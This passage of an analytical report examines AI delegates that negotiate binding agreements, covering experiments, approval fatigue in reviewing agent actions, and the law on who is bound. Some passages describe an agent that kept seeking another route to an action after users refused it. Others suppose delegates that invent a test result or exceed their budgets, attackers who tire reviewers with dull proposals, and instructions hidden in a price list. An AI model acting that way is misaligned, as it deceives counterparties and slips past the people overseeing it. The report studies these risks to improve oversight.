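| Delegate games | 3.29 | 3.11 |

AI offers did about equally well in the delegate and adviser games. Most of the delegate games' advantage came from trades that people proposed themselves. Delegates may have raised everyone's standards by making better offers, although the adviser games had almost as many successful AI offers without the same improvement. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the model took over ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer, which left people with an adviser or a coach less time to think.

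Players who never used the delegate for an offer seemed to benefit from its presence. Their average surplus was 21.6% higher than that of players in the all-human games, and slightly higher than that of players who did use it. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that delegates will exploit people who bargain for themselves. But the 21.6% difference narrowly misses significance even before correction (p = 0.054), and Zhu and colleagues warn that the better bargainers may have chosen to play unaided.

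### What the chips leave out

The experimenters had fixed the value of every chip, so a player's override could not reflect a preference that the AI had missed. It could help only if the player was better at the game than the AI. Outside the game, an override can also add something the instructions left out, as the man in Project Deal could have done before his agent bought him a second snowboard.

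Some overrides might also have made sense outside the game. People tend to propose modest, even swaps, which can build trust, but nine turns with anonymous strangers were too few for players to benefit from that trust. A director who softens an offer to Birch may be protecting a relationship that Alder needs for years.

The experiment also didn't include anything like level 3, where Alder's delegate would do all the bargaining and the board would vote once on the final package. The results are a fair argument against having directors edit each offer, but they give little guidance on whether the board should hold that final vote.

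### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The chip players ignored much of the AI's advice, but professional analysts in a randomised trial mostly followed the advice they received. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

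*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices that each analyst had to make, none with a single right answer. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and another was whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

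The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they were asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Many of the analysts may have had no view of their own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions. But even when an analyst had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

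Both options were reasonable each time, so the analysts made no mistake by following the agent, and the 86% can't be used as a failure rate in the break-even rule. The agent may well have improved the work overall. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and in 55% of those done without it.

The trial shows that an expert's approval may not be an independent judgement. Suppose Alder would accept either a 32-day delay with full access for outside testers or a 45-day delay with partial access. Alder's board will probably approve whichever package its delegate brings back with a good argument. The board can still reject any deal worse than no agreement, but the delegate in effect chooses among the deals that are better than none. Birch could then influence Alder's board by influencing Alder's delegate.

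Earlier choices can also settle a later vote. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But its leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. A board that votes carefully on a delay may therefore decide little if its delegate has already chosen how to measure the cost of waiting.

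KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned leaning made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many companies used the same model, their boards' approvals would tend to go the same way, so approval would give little protection against errors that the delegates share.

Alder's directors might be harder to sway than the analysts, who knew their methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience, and the agent had instructions to argue for one side. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for each option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. Asking first would probably help only partly, because analysts who had stated a view often gave it up.

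### Approving by habit

Much of the recent evidence on repeated approval comes from programmers, whose agents can ask permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of how well they review, since most requests are harmless. If 2% of the bakery's purchases were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. A better measure is the share of bad requests that people stop. In an Anthropic test of this, reported by the software vendor Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.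 A classifier, a separate AI model that checks each command, blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall during the session. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Consistent with this decline, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that asks a person to approve 300 actions may be less safe than one that asks about five, because each request uses up some of the attention the person will need for the dangerous one. An attacker can exploit this. Birch's delegate, for example, could send thirty dull proposals that need the board's approval before the one that matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them a harmless-looking summary.

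Approval requests also fail when they leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned approval off or let everything through automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For Alder's board, a notice saying "12-day delay, standard terms" would be similarly unhelpful if it didn't mention that this was the third delay to the same model.

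Even a conscientious reviewer may not have enough time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### Whole plans and samples

An agent can ask for approval less often by asking about its whole plan at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, described in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the agent lists everything it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They are clearly reading the plans more closely, although a rejection may only mean that they want something done differently. The rejection rate also doesn't show how many bad plans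 they approve.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, which is another reason to review actions together. A board that saw Alder's five 12-day delays side by side would notice if they all held back the same model. But the agent may depart from an approved plan, so a gate still has to compare each agreement with what the board approved.

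Reviewing a sample also saves attention, but if 10,000 bakeries' delegates all make the same mistake, ten reviewers will reliably catch it only if each is quite likely to notice it. At the 17% detection rate the testers managed early in a session, ten independent reviewers would have an 84% chance of catching it, and 25 would have a 99% chance. At the 5% rate they managed when tired, reaching 99% would take 90 reviewers. Even 25 reviews take far less work than 10,000, but a sample will miss most mistakes that affect only one bakery.

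For those isolated mistakes, it helps to put the most suspicious cases first. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as possible scams and explains its verdict on each. Compared with a control group, analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real scams per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Both the sorting and the explanations contributed. An email either is a scam or isn't, so analysts can check an explanation against facts, but an explanation of why Alder should prefer 45 days to 32 could persuade the board without such a check.

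### Fewer approvals or better ones

One response to weak approval is to drop it. This is right for the bakery even if its reviewer never tires, because a perfect reviewer would cost £2.30 per purchase and prevent an expected loss of only £1.60. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about routine commands and had the classifier review them instead.

With a 40-day delay, a board that caught 13.6% of bad deals would prevent an expected loss of £54,400 at a cost of £90,000. Abolishing the vote would save money, but improving it might save more. If doubling the £15,000 spent on review raised the catch rate to 50%, the board would prevent £200,000 of losses at a cost of £105,000.

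Fatigue is also unlikely to be a problem there. Under its cap of 60 days a year, Alder can make at most one agreement longer than 30 days, so its directors probably wouldn't vote out of habit unless Birch flooded them with proposals. They are more likely to defer to a persuasive delegate, and extra time would reduce that deference only if they used it to form their own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that software flag low-quality approvals. Alder's directors could each write down the delay they would want, and why, before opening the delegate's proposal.

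Replacing the board with an AI reviewer is less promising than the classifier's 89% suggests. A model can look for dangers that anyone could list in advance, such as deleting a customer database, but if the board forgot to mention something to its delegate, it probably hasn't told the reviewer either. AI reviewers can make mistakes even when the rules are clear, and ambiguity makes this worse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant requests and an AI reviewer they can barely control.

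The evidence therefore favours automatic checks for whatever a principal can write down, and human review for a few decisions where unwritten wishes matter and a mistake would be hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action, and carry stronger warnings if not. But it also reports that when one interviewee refused several requests, the agent kept looking for another way to do the same thing.

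### Would a veto window work better?

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise they did not test. The delegate's trade would wait in a queue, with the reasons for it shown to the user, and go through unless the user cancelled it in time. They think this might preserve the gain from delegation and restore users' sense of control. They also warn that users who feel obliged to check every trade will lose much of the benefit.

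A veto window can give a misleading sense of control, because it doesn't make anybody read more carefully. Suppose one director leaves messages unopened and another clicks "approve" on all of them. If deals need approval, a bad one fails with the first director and passes with the second. Under a veto window it passes with both, because neither objects. The advantage of the window is that good deals no longer fail because a message went unread, so it suits agreements that are usually good and do little harm when they are bad.

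People who stop approving each step sometimes still intervene. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let their agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. However, those users were watching work in progress, which makes it easier to stay involved than receiving notices of finished agreements does. They also weren't especially good at choosing when to interrupt. Anthropic reports that users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while the agent checked in with them roughly twice as often on the complex tasks. Alder's gate should therefore flag unusual agreements for the directors, who may not spot them unprompted.

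If any one of six directors could object during Alder's 24-hour window, and each had a 17% chance of noticing a bad deal, at least one would notice it 67% of the time. That assumes they miss things independently, which is doubtful if all six read the same delegate-written summary. Alder could measure the actual rate by planting flawed agreements among the real notices, with the gate set never to sign them, and counting how many draw an objection. If the directors stop only one in twenty, the window adds a day's delay and almost no protection, and the board should either let agreements of this kind bind immediately or vote on them.

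## Who is bound and who pays when an AI delegate agrees

If a delegate closes a bad deal and nobody stops it in time, the principal usually has to honour it legally. Courts mostly judge agreement by what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person on the other side, and give little weight to what the party privately thought. A contract can therefore bind a customer who signed without reading, or a company whose computer agreed to terms that no employee had seen.

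### Contracts that no person saw

Courts accepted such contracts long before AI agents existed. In a case reported in 1971, the English judge Lord Denning held that the owner of a car-park ticket machine makes an offer by keeping the machine ready to take money, and that a driver accepts by putting the money in. In a later English case, insurers had put their acceptance criteria into software for brokers, which priced each application, checked whether it met the criteria and issued the policy. The court held that the policy bound the insurer even before the insurer knew of it. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on that case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned contracts between two trading programs.

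In the United States, every state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures, has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, as a shopper does by pressing a "buy" button. Ordinary law determines the terms of the contract. According to the drafters' official comment, an electronic agent is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results. The comment adds that programs may come to learn from experience and modify their own instructions, in which case courts would have to decide how the act applies to them.

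Section 14 answers the objection that no person reviewed the agreement, but it doesn't settle whose contract it is. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addresses that question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for national legislatures to copy. The model law expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models do. Article 7 contains the rules for attributing an automated system's action to a person.

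- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The official guide from UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
- Nobody can escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Article 8 makes an exception for unexpected actions. The other side can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The parties can agree to different terms. UNCITRAL made this article optional because some drafters thought existing law on mistakes was enough and feared that a special rule would interfere with it.

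No country appears in UNCITRAL's records as having adopted the model law. UNCITRAL (2025) reported no enactments during 2024, and the September 2026 overview from UNCITRAL (2026), which tracks many of its other texts by country, has no column for this one. According to UNCITRAL, 88 states have legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 model law on electronic commerce. The newer rules may spread as part of a package. In May 2026, UNCITRAL's secretariat outlined a single text that would merge them with five older ones (UNCITRAL, 2026), and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the recent model laws together. For now, a court would probably decide a dispute between the bakery and its mill under general contract law.

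### Why software makes a poor agent in law

People have long made contracts through other people, and agency law decides when those contracts are binding. Suppose the bakery employs a human buyer and tells her to pay no more than £23 a sack.

- She has actual authority to buy at £23 or less, because the owner gave it to her.
- She may have apparent authority to pay more. If the owner has introduced her to the mill as the person who handles flour, the mill can reasonably assume that she may agree to £23.80, unless it knows about the limit.
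- If she had no authority of either kind, the owner can still ratify the purchase, by approving it or by keeping the flour once she knows the facts. The contract then binds as if the buyer had had authority all along.

These rules work partly because the buyer is a person others can sue. If she breaks her instructions, the bakery can claim its loss from her. If she had no power to bind the bakery, the mill can claim against her for saying she did. She also owes the bakery loyalty and reasonable care, so it has a claim if she takes a bribe or never checks the price.

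Software has no legal duties, cannot own property and cannot be sued. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, therefore doesn't accept a computer program as an agent. The UNCITRAL guide likewise describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Legally, the delegate's message is the bakery's own, as if the owner had sent it by post.

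Because the agent cannot bear the loss itself, the loss must fall on the principal, the counterparty or the company that supplied the software, and courts have good reasons to start with the principal. The bakery chose the delegate, wrote its mandate and could have had its deals checked before they became binding, whereas the mill could do none of these things. If the bakery could disown any deal in which its delegate had erred, it could wait to see how the price of flour moved and then claim error only in the deals that had turned out badly.

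Some lawyers doubt that this reasoning applies to a delegate that sets the terms by its own judgement. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. This objection is weak against the bakery's mandate, which specifies the goods, the quantity and the top price, but would be stronger against ClawBank's instruction to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Even then, a court might hold that anyone who lets software make offers to strangers has shown as much intent as those strangers can be expected to look for.

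### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine, the cryptocurrency platform that lost in court after reversing completed trades, also placed its own orders to keep the market supplied. The problem developed over six days in April 2017.

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and overlooked a necessary change to the program that placed its orders. The program accounted for roughly 98% of such trading on the platform, and it stopped posting new orders to exchange ether for bitcoin.
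2. By 19 April few orders were left. From the remaining prices, the platform's software concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best price available.
3. A trading firm called B2C2 had a program that set its prices by looking at other people's orders. Finding too few, it fell back on a price that its programmer had entered for an empty market, 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
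4. The platform matched the orders in 13 trades. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoins, and received about 3,093 bitcoins.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

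Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew and intended, because B2C2's program was deterministic and what it did on 19 April followed from his instructions. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept a price of 10 bitcoins, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. They counted anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and lets the program keep running can't plead ignorance.

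The evidence favoured Boonen. He had started with a much higher fallback price and lowered it twice. He thought a trade at the fallback price was unlikely and had set it mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The majority compared this to a person who accepts a stranger's offer because somebody else lied to him. The contract stands if the stranger knew nothing of the lie. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and the majority saw no reason to give them one afterwards.

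Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made no sense to ask what Boonen had foreseen, because nobody could have predicted this chain of events. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Such a trader would plainly have recognised a malfunction, since B2C2's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and would have let the court set the trades aside under a flexible remedy that protected any innocent buyer to whom B2C2 had already resold the bitcoins. He stressed that B2C2 would have lost only a windfall if the trades were reversed.

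### Whose knowledge counts when the program is a language model

The majority's test depends on the program being deterministic, and a language model usually isn't. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". No engineer at the model's developer decided how the bakery's delegate would answer the mill. The nearest equivalent to Boonen is probably the bakery's owner, because she wrote the mandate. If she had told the delegate to accept any offer that looked like a typing error, she would have had the intention that the court did not find in Boonen.

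A harder case arises if only the delegate notices the error. Suppose the mill's system offers flour at £2.20 a sack instead of £22. The delegate records in its log that the price is probably a slip and accepts before the mill can correct it, and no person at the bakery knows. Under the majority's test, the mill might have to deliver the flour, or at least to argue that the owner should have foreseen this. If a human buyer had done the same, agency law would have treated her knowledge as the bakery's, and the mill would have won easily. A bakery shouldn't be better off for having replaced its buyer with software, and Mance's test avoids that result because any honest trader would have recognised the slip.

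His approach makes contracts somewhat less certain, since a losing party will be tempted to call any bad price a fundamental error. But it covers only errors that would be obvious at once to both sides, and it is hard to dispute that a price of a tenth of the market rate, or 250 times it, is such an error.

UNCITRAL's Article 8 seems closer to Mance's view, because it depends on what the other side could reasonably be expected to have known. But it might not have changed the result in Singapore. The guide doesn't specify whether the test is what B2C2 knew during the night, when its staff knew nothing, or the next morning, when they understood immediately. Quoine's term making completed trades irreversible might also have counted as an agreement to exclude the article. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on whose state of mind matters when a system acts alone, but left the question to judges.

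### An airline and its chatbot

Even when a delegate makes no contract, its principal may have to pay for what it says. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, involved a passenger who had booked flights after his grandmother died. Air Canada's website chatbot had told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

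Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had taken too little care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

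The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the case doesn't decide when a chatbot can make a contract. The case matters for delegates because they make factual statements while they negotiate. If Alder's delegate invented a test result to persuade Birch to accept a longer delay, Birch might have a claim against Alder even if the two never reached an agreement.

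There doesn't yet seem to be a leading decision from 2025 or 2026 on a contract that a language model negotiated and closed, so the outcomes below are predictions based on older rules.

### Three errors and who bears the loss

Suppose in each case that the bakery has no gate, the mill dealt with the delegate in the ordinary way, and the bakery's ceiling is £23 a sack.

| What went wrong | If the mandate is private | If the mill has seen the mandate |
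|---|---|---|
| The delegate agrees to £23.80 | The bakery probably has to pay | The mill probably can't enforce the price |
| The delegate agrees to £22.90 when the mill would have taken £21 | The bakery has to pay | The bakery has to pay |
| The mill tricks the delegate into a bad deal | The bakery can probably cancel and claim its loss, if it can prove the trick | The same, but proof matters less if the deal breaks a limit |

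At £23.80 a sack, the bakery is bound and loses £32 on forty sacks. The mill could not have known about the ceiling, and the price gave it no reason for suspicion. Apparent authority, attribution and Article 8 all lead to this result. At £238 a sack, the bakery would have a good plea of mistake, because any mill would recognise a misplaced decimal point.

If the mill has seen the ceiling, it can't reasonably believe that the delegate may go above it. Agency law would then protect the bakery, and a court could apply the same reasoning to software even without calling it an agent. Article 8 is a less reliable defence than it looks, because the bakery would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its delegate to break the limit. Some models have exceeded their budgets in experiments, so the mill could reply that any informed user expects this occasionally.

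An agreed procedure, which takes priority under Article 7, is a better protection. If the bakery and the mill agree in writing that no order counts as the bakery's until its gate has signed, an unsigned order at £23.80 is not the bakery's act. Alder and Birch already have such a term in their framework agreement. This kind of term also lets the principal keep its number secret, as Northland might under treaty law.

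If the delegate stays within its limits but bargains badly, contract law offers the principal almost no remedy. Courts don't cancel a contract because one side could have done better. Nor would they release Alder if its delegate accepted a 12-day delay without access for outside testers because the board forgot to make access a condition. Publishing the mandate may even weaken the principal's position, since it can hardly call a deal unexpected after announcing that it would accept those terms.

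A principal with a human agent could claim that the agent had been careless. With software, the equivalent claim is against the supplier and depends on what the supplier promised. The UNCITRAL model law does not change such claims. They are hard to win because the bakery would need to show that a software defect, and not ordinary negotiation against a tougher opponent, led to the £22.90 price.

The law protects the principal most when the counterparty has cheated. If the mill hides an instruction in its price list that makes the delegate accept a two-year contract, the bakery can ask a court to set the contract aside for fraud or misrepresentation, and can claim damages. It can also rely on Article 8 where a country has enacted it, because the mill plainly knew that the bakery didn't expect the result. The mill might argue that it deceived only a machine. England's Fraud Act 2006 rules out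 that defence in criminal law by covering false statements submitted to a device. A civil court would probably reach the same result by treating a false statement to the delegate as one made to the bakery.

The bakery's practical difficulty is finding the hidden text and proving that it changed the delegate's decision, which is another reason to keep a log of every message. An invented deadline is harder to challenge than a planted instruction because it looks like ordinary bargaining and may not have affected the price.

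The outcome changes if an outsider did the cheating. Suppose a short-seller forges a report that persuades Alder's delegate to accept a 12-day delay, and Birch knows nothing about it. Birch is like the innocent stranger in the Singapore majority's comparison, so the delay probably binds Alder, which can only pursue the forger. Even a clear right to cancel may be of little use to Alder once it has waited out the delay.

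### Private rules

Since an agreed procedure takes priority, parties can settle many of these questions themselves before a legislature does. Several groups are working on terms that parties could use. The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol dates from June 2026, and in October Anthropic consulted law firms on norms for negotiation by AI agents. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), from the institute's project on contracts between businesses, is in its seventh draft and has not yet been approved by the institute. UNCITRAL has put automated contracting on its list of future work, according to eTrade for all.

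Private terms bind only those who accept them. That is enough for Alder and Birch, or for a bakery and its regular mill, because they can sign a page of terms before their delegates first meet. The page should specify which key or gate's signature counts as acceptance, how far a price may stray from the market before either side can cancel, how many hours they have to do so, and who will hear a dispute. Quoine's contract with its customers had no such cancellation clause. Quoine had stated on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that the statement wasn't part of the contract.

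Such terms help much less when a delegate meets thousands of strangers. A marketplace could require everyone who joins to accept the same rules, as stock exchanges do. Without a marketplace, each side might send its own terms, and the delegates would have to negotiate those before the price.

### Insurance and the developer

A principal that has to bear its delegate's errors may want to insure against them. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the company Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. But since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a bakery's existing policy may not cover its delegate.

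A mandate with a firm cap makes insurance easier to price, because the insurer knows the most one delegate can commit. Errors shared by every copy of a model remain a problem, and an insurer will either charge for them or limit how many users of one model it covers.

A principal may also try to recover losses from the developer, but the law gives them only limited ways to do so. Suppliers' terms commonly restrict what a business customer can claim. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, property damage and loss of data, so a principal whose agent merely overpaid gets nothing under it. California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's, though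 the claimant still has to prove everything else.

One argument for making developers pay more is that only the developer can correct a fault shared by 10,000 delegates, and no bakery will go to court over £80. But a developer can't know what flour is worth to each bakery, and if it had to cover every bad bargain, it would charge for that or refuse to let its model close deals. A workable division of liability would hold the developer to its promises about the software, such as never exceeding a stated limit, and leave the principal with the consequences of the limits it chose.

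## Whether agreements no person approved are legitimate

Legitimacy is about whether the people who have to live with an agreement have good reason to accept it. This is separate from legal validity, which covers whether the agreement binds and who is liable if it goes wrong. A legally valid decision can still lack legitimacy. For example, if half a country has no vote, a tax that its parliament passes by the proper procedure is valid, but the people without a vote have good reason to object to it.

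The difference hardly matters for the bakery, because the owner wrote the mandate and loses the money herself if the price is bad. It matters much more when a delegate binds people who did not help write its mandate, such as the citizens of Northland.

### Consent given in advance

The main defence of standing authority is that whoever consents to a mandate consents to everything it permits. Alder's board authorized any matched delay of up to 14 days, so it has already agreed to one of 12 days. In the same way, someone who gives a friend £20 to buy any bottle of red wine has agreed to a Rioja she has never heard of. People often bind themselves by general descriptions, as when an employee agrees to do what the job requires without a list of tasks.

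This argument is sound when the principal could roughly picture the agreements in the range and would have accepted any of them. It gets weaker when a permitted agreement has an effect that nobody considered. Suppose Alder's next model contains the fix for a security fault in its current one. A 12-day delay would leave Alder's customers exposed to the fault for that much longer, but the gate would still sign the agreement because every term is on the standard form.

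The board knew that circumstances might change, so it can't tell Birch that it never agreed. But it adopted the mandate to make releases safer, and this delay makes them less safe. Alder can honestly tell its customers that the board chose a rule that could leave them exposed, but not that the board chose to leave them exposed.

Legislators take a similar risk when they give power to an agency. In 1996, the US Congress passed a law that makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund for services to rural areas, poor households, schools and others. Congress described the service as an "evolving level", so it accepted subsidies for technologies it could not have named. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The majority reasoned that the agency could still fund only essential, affordable and widely used services, and only for the recipients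 Congress had chosen.

The challengers wanted Congress to set a maximum amount or rate. The majority answered that an agency can have almost boundless power under a numerical limit, and that criteria in words can constrain it tightly. Alder's 14-day limit has the same weakness because it restricts the length of a delay but not the reason for it. The board could add that delays must be for completing outside tests. A gate can't check a delay's purpose, so the delegate would have to refer doubtful cases to a person, and the board would have to review past agreements before renewing the mandate.

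### Small agreements that add up to a policy

Krier's truck fees pose a harder problem. Suppose two parallel streets have fifty homes each. The residents of the richer street together ask 40p per diesel truck, and the residents of the poorer street together ask 10p, partly because they need the money. All 200 trucks a day take the poorer street, so each household there earns 40p a day, or £146 a year.

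Every household accepted its share of 10p for a truck, but nobody asked whether the street should become the truck route. The residents might have wanted far more than £146 a year for that. One resident could tell her agent to raise its price as traffic grows, but that would help only a little because hers is one of fifty prices that make up the fee.

Krier recognises part of this problem, giving the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and so sells a factory the right to pollute. He proposes subsidised agents for people on low incomes, and would leave some questions, such as a neighbourhood's character, to votes in which wealth doesn't count. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's site objects that a world of contracts for everything might still favour people with better agents. Experiments in which stronger models got better prices give that worry some support.

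Somebody also has to notice that a question needs a vote. The truck route results from 73,000 separate fees a year and never comes before the council as a proposal. The council could publish the traffic on each street every three months and vote whenever traffic on any street doubles, so that people decide the policy without approving individual trucks.

### Who can explain the deal

Parliament can ask a minister who agrees to a 30-day pause in AI training why she didn't hold out for 20 days. But when an AI delegate settles the length in a second, no official has weighed it, so none can give the reason for it. The delegate will explain its choice if asked, but the explanation may not match what led to the choice.

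English courts distrust reasons that officials supply only after somebody challenges a decision, because even an honest official may invent a justification. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024) argues that courts should be equally suspicious of such reasons for automated decisions. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, adds that if an authority can't explain how its system works, a court may have to presume the decision unlawful and make a human official take it again. That remedy would be of little use to Northland, which can't retake a decision that already binds it to Southland.

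A defender of standing authority can reply that human approval often falls short of this ideal too. Legislators vote on trade agreements thousands of pages long that most of them haven't read. They can't explain the details any better than a minister can explain what her delegate signed. A mandate can fit on one page, and parliament can debate it openly before it binds anyone. Northland's parliament would probably take more care in a month-long debate about all pauses of up to 30 days than in its ninth vote of the year on a particular pause.

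The reply is right about reading, but a signature also makes somebody responsible. A minister who signs an unread treaty can still lose her job over it. Sales mentions a proposal that every automated decision should have a named official accountable for it. The minister who signs the mandate could be that official if the mandate is narrow enough. If it allows a pause of one to 30 days, she can explain why any length in that range was acceptable. She could not explain the terms reached under a mandate to agree to "whatever promotes safe AI", because the delegate would be making all the important choices.

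Open debate would also reveal Northland's real limit to Southland. To avoid that, parliament could debate the subject, the purpose and an outer limit of 45 days, while a small committee sets the real limit and publishes it when the mandate expires. Citizens could judge the real limit only then. That delay is tolerable for a three-month mandate, but if the limit stays secret for decades, the reply no longer answers the objection.

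### Handing on a public power

A company's board has wide freedom to delegate, but a public official holds powers that a legislature granted for particular purposes. Sales explains two rules of English public law that restrict what the official can do with those powers.

- If parliament gives a decision to a particular person, that person can't pass it to someone else without authority. Ministers' own staff may usually decide in the minister's name, but Sales warns that nobody should assume this permission extends to software.
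- An official with a discretion can't settle every case in advance. The official may adopt a general policy but must remain willing to listen to a case that doesn't fit it.

Suppose a statute lets Northland's minister agree to a pause when she considers it in the national interest. A delegate that binds Northland makes that judgement for her, which may break the first rule. A gate that signs every pause under 30 days may break the second. One of Sales's examples of improper delegation is a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice, so requiring the minister's approval would solve this only if she had the time and competence to refuse.

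The safest solution is a statute that expressly allows the delegate to act. Even then, Sales thinks some public functions are legitimate only if a person performs them.

American law has a further limit on giving public power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of their industry, because those producers' interests often conflicted with those of the producers they would bind. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

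The 1936 objection could easily apply to AI delegates. If Northland uses a model to negotiate a training pause, and the pause would restrict the company that supplied the model, that company has an interest in the result and some influence over the negotiator. Northland should use a model from elsewhere, or at least have someone outside the company test the one it supplied.

The 2025 case also involved a private body, a non-profit company that forecasts the cost of the subsidies. Its forecasts help determine the charge that telecommunications companies pay. The charge counts as approved if the agency makes no change within 14 days. The challengers said this approval was too often automatic. The US Supreme Court found it sufficient that the forecasts could not take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

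That is weaker support for veto windows than it seems, because the agency reviews the forecasts and publishes the charge before its 14 days begin. Those days only give it a second chance to change its mind, whereas Alder's board may let its veto window pass without any person having looked at the agreement. The court was also deciding whether the agency had kept its power, and a reviewer with full power to refuse deals can still miss most of the bad ones.

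### A letter that no official had read

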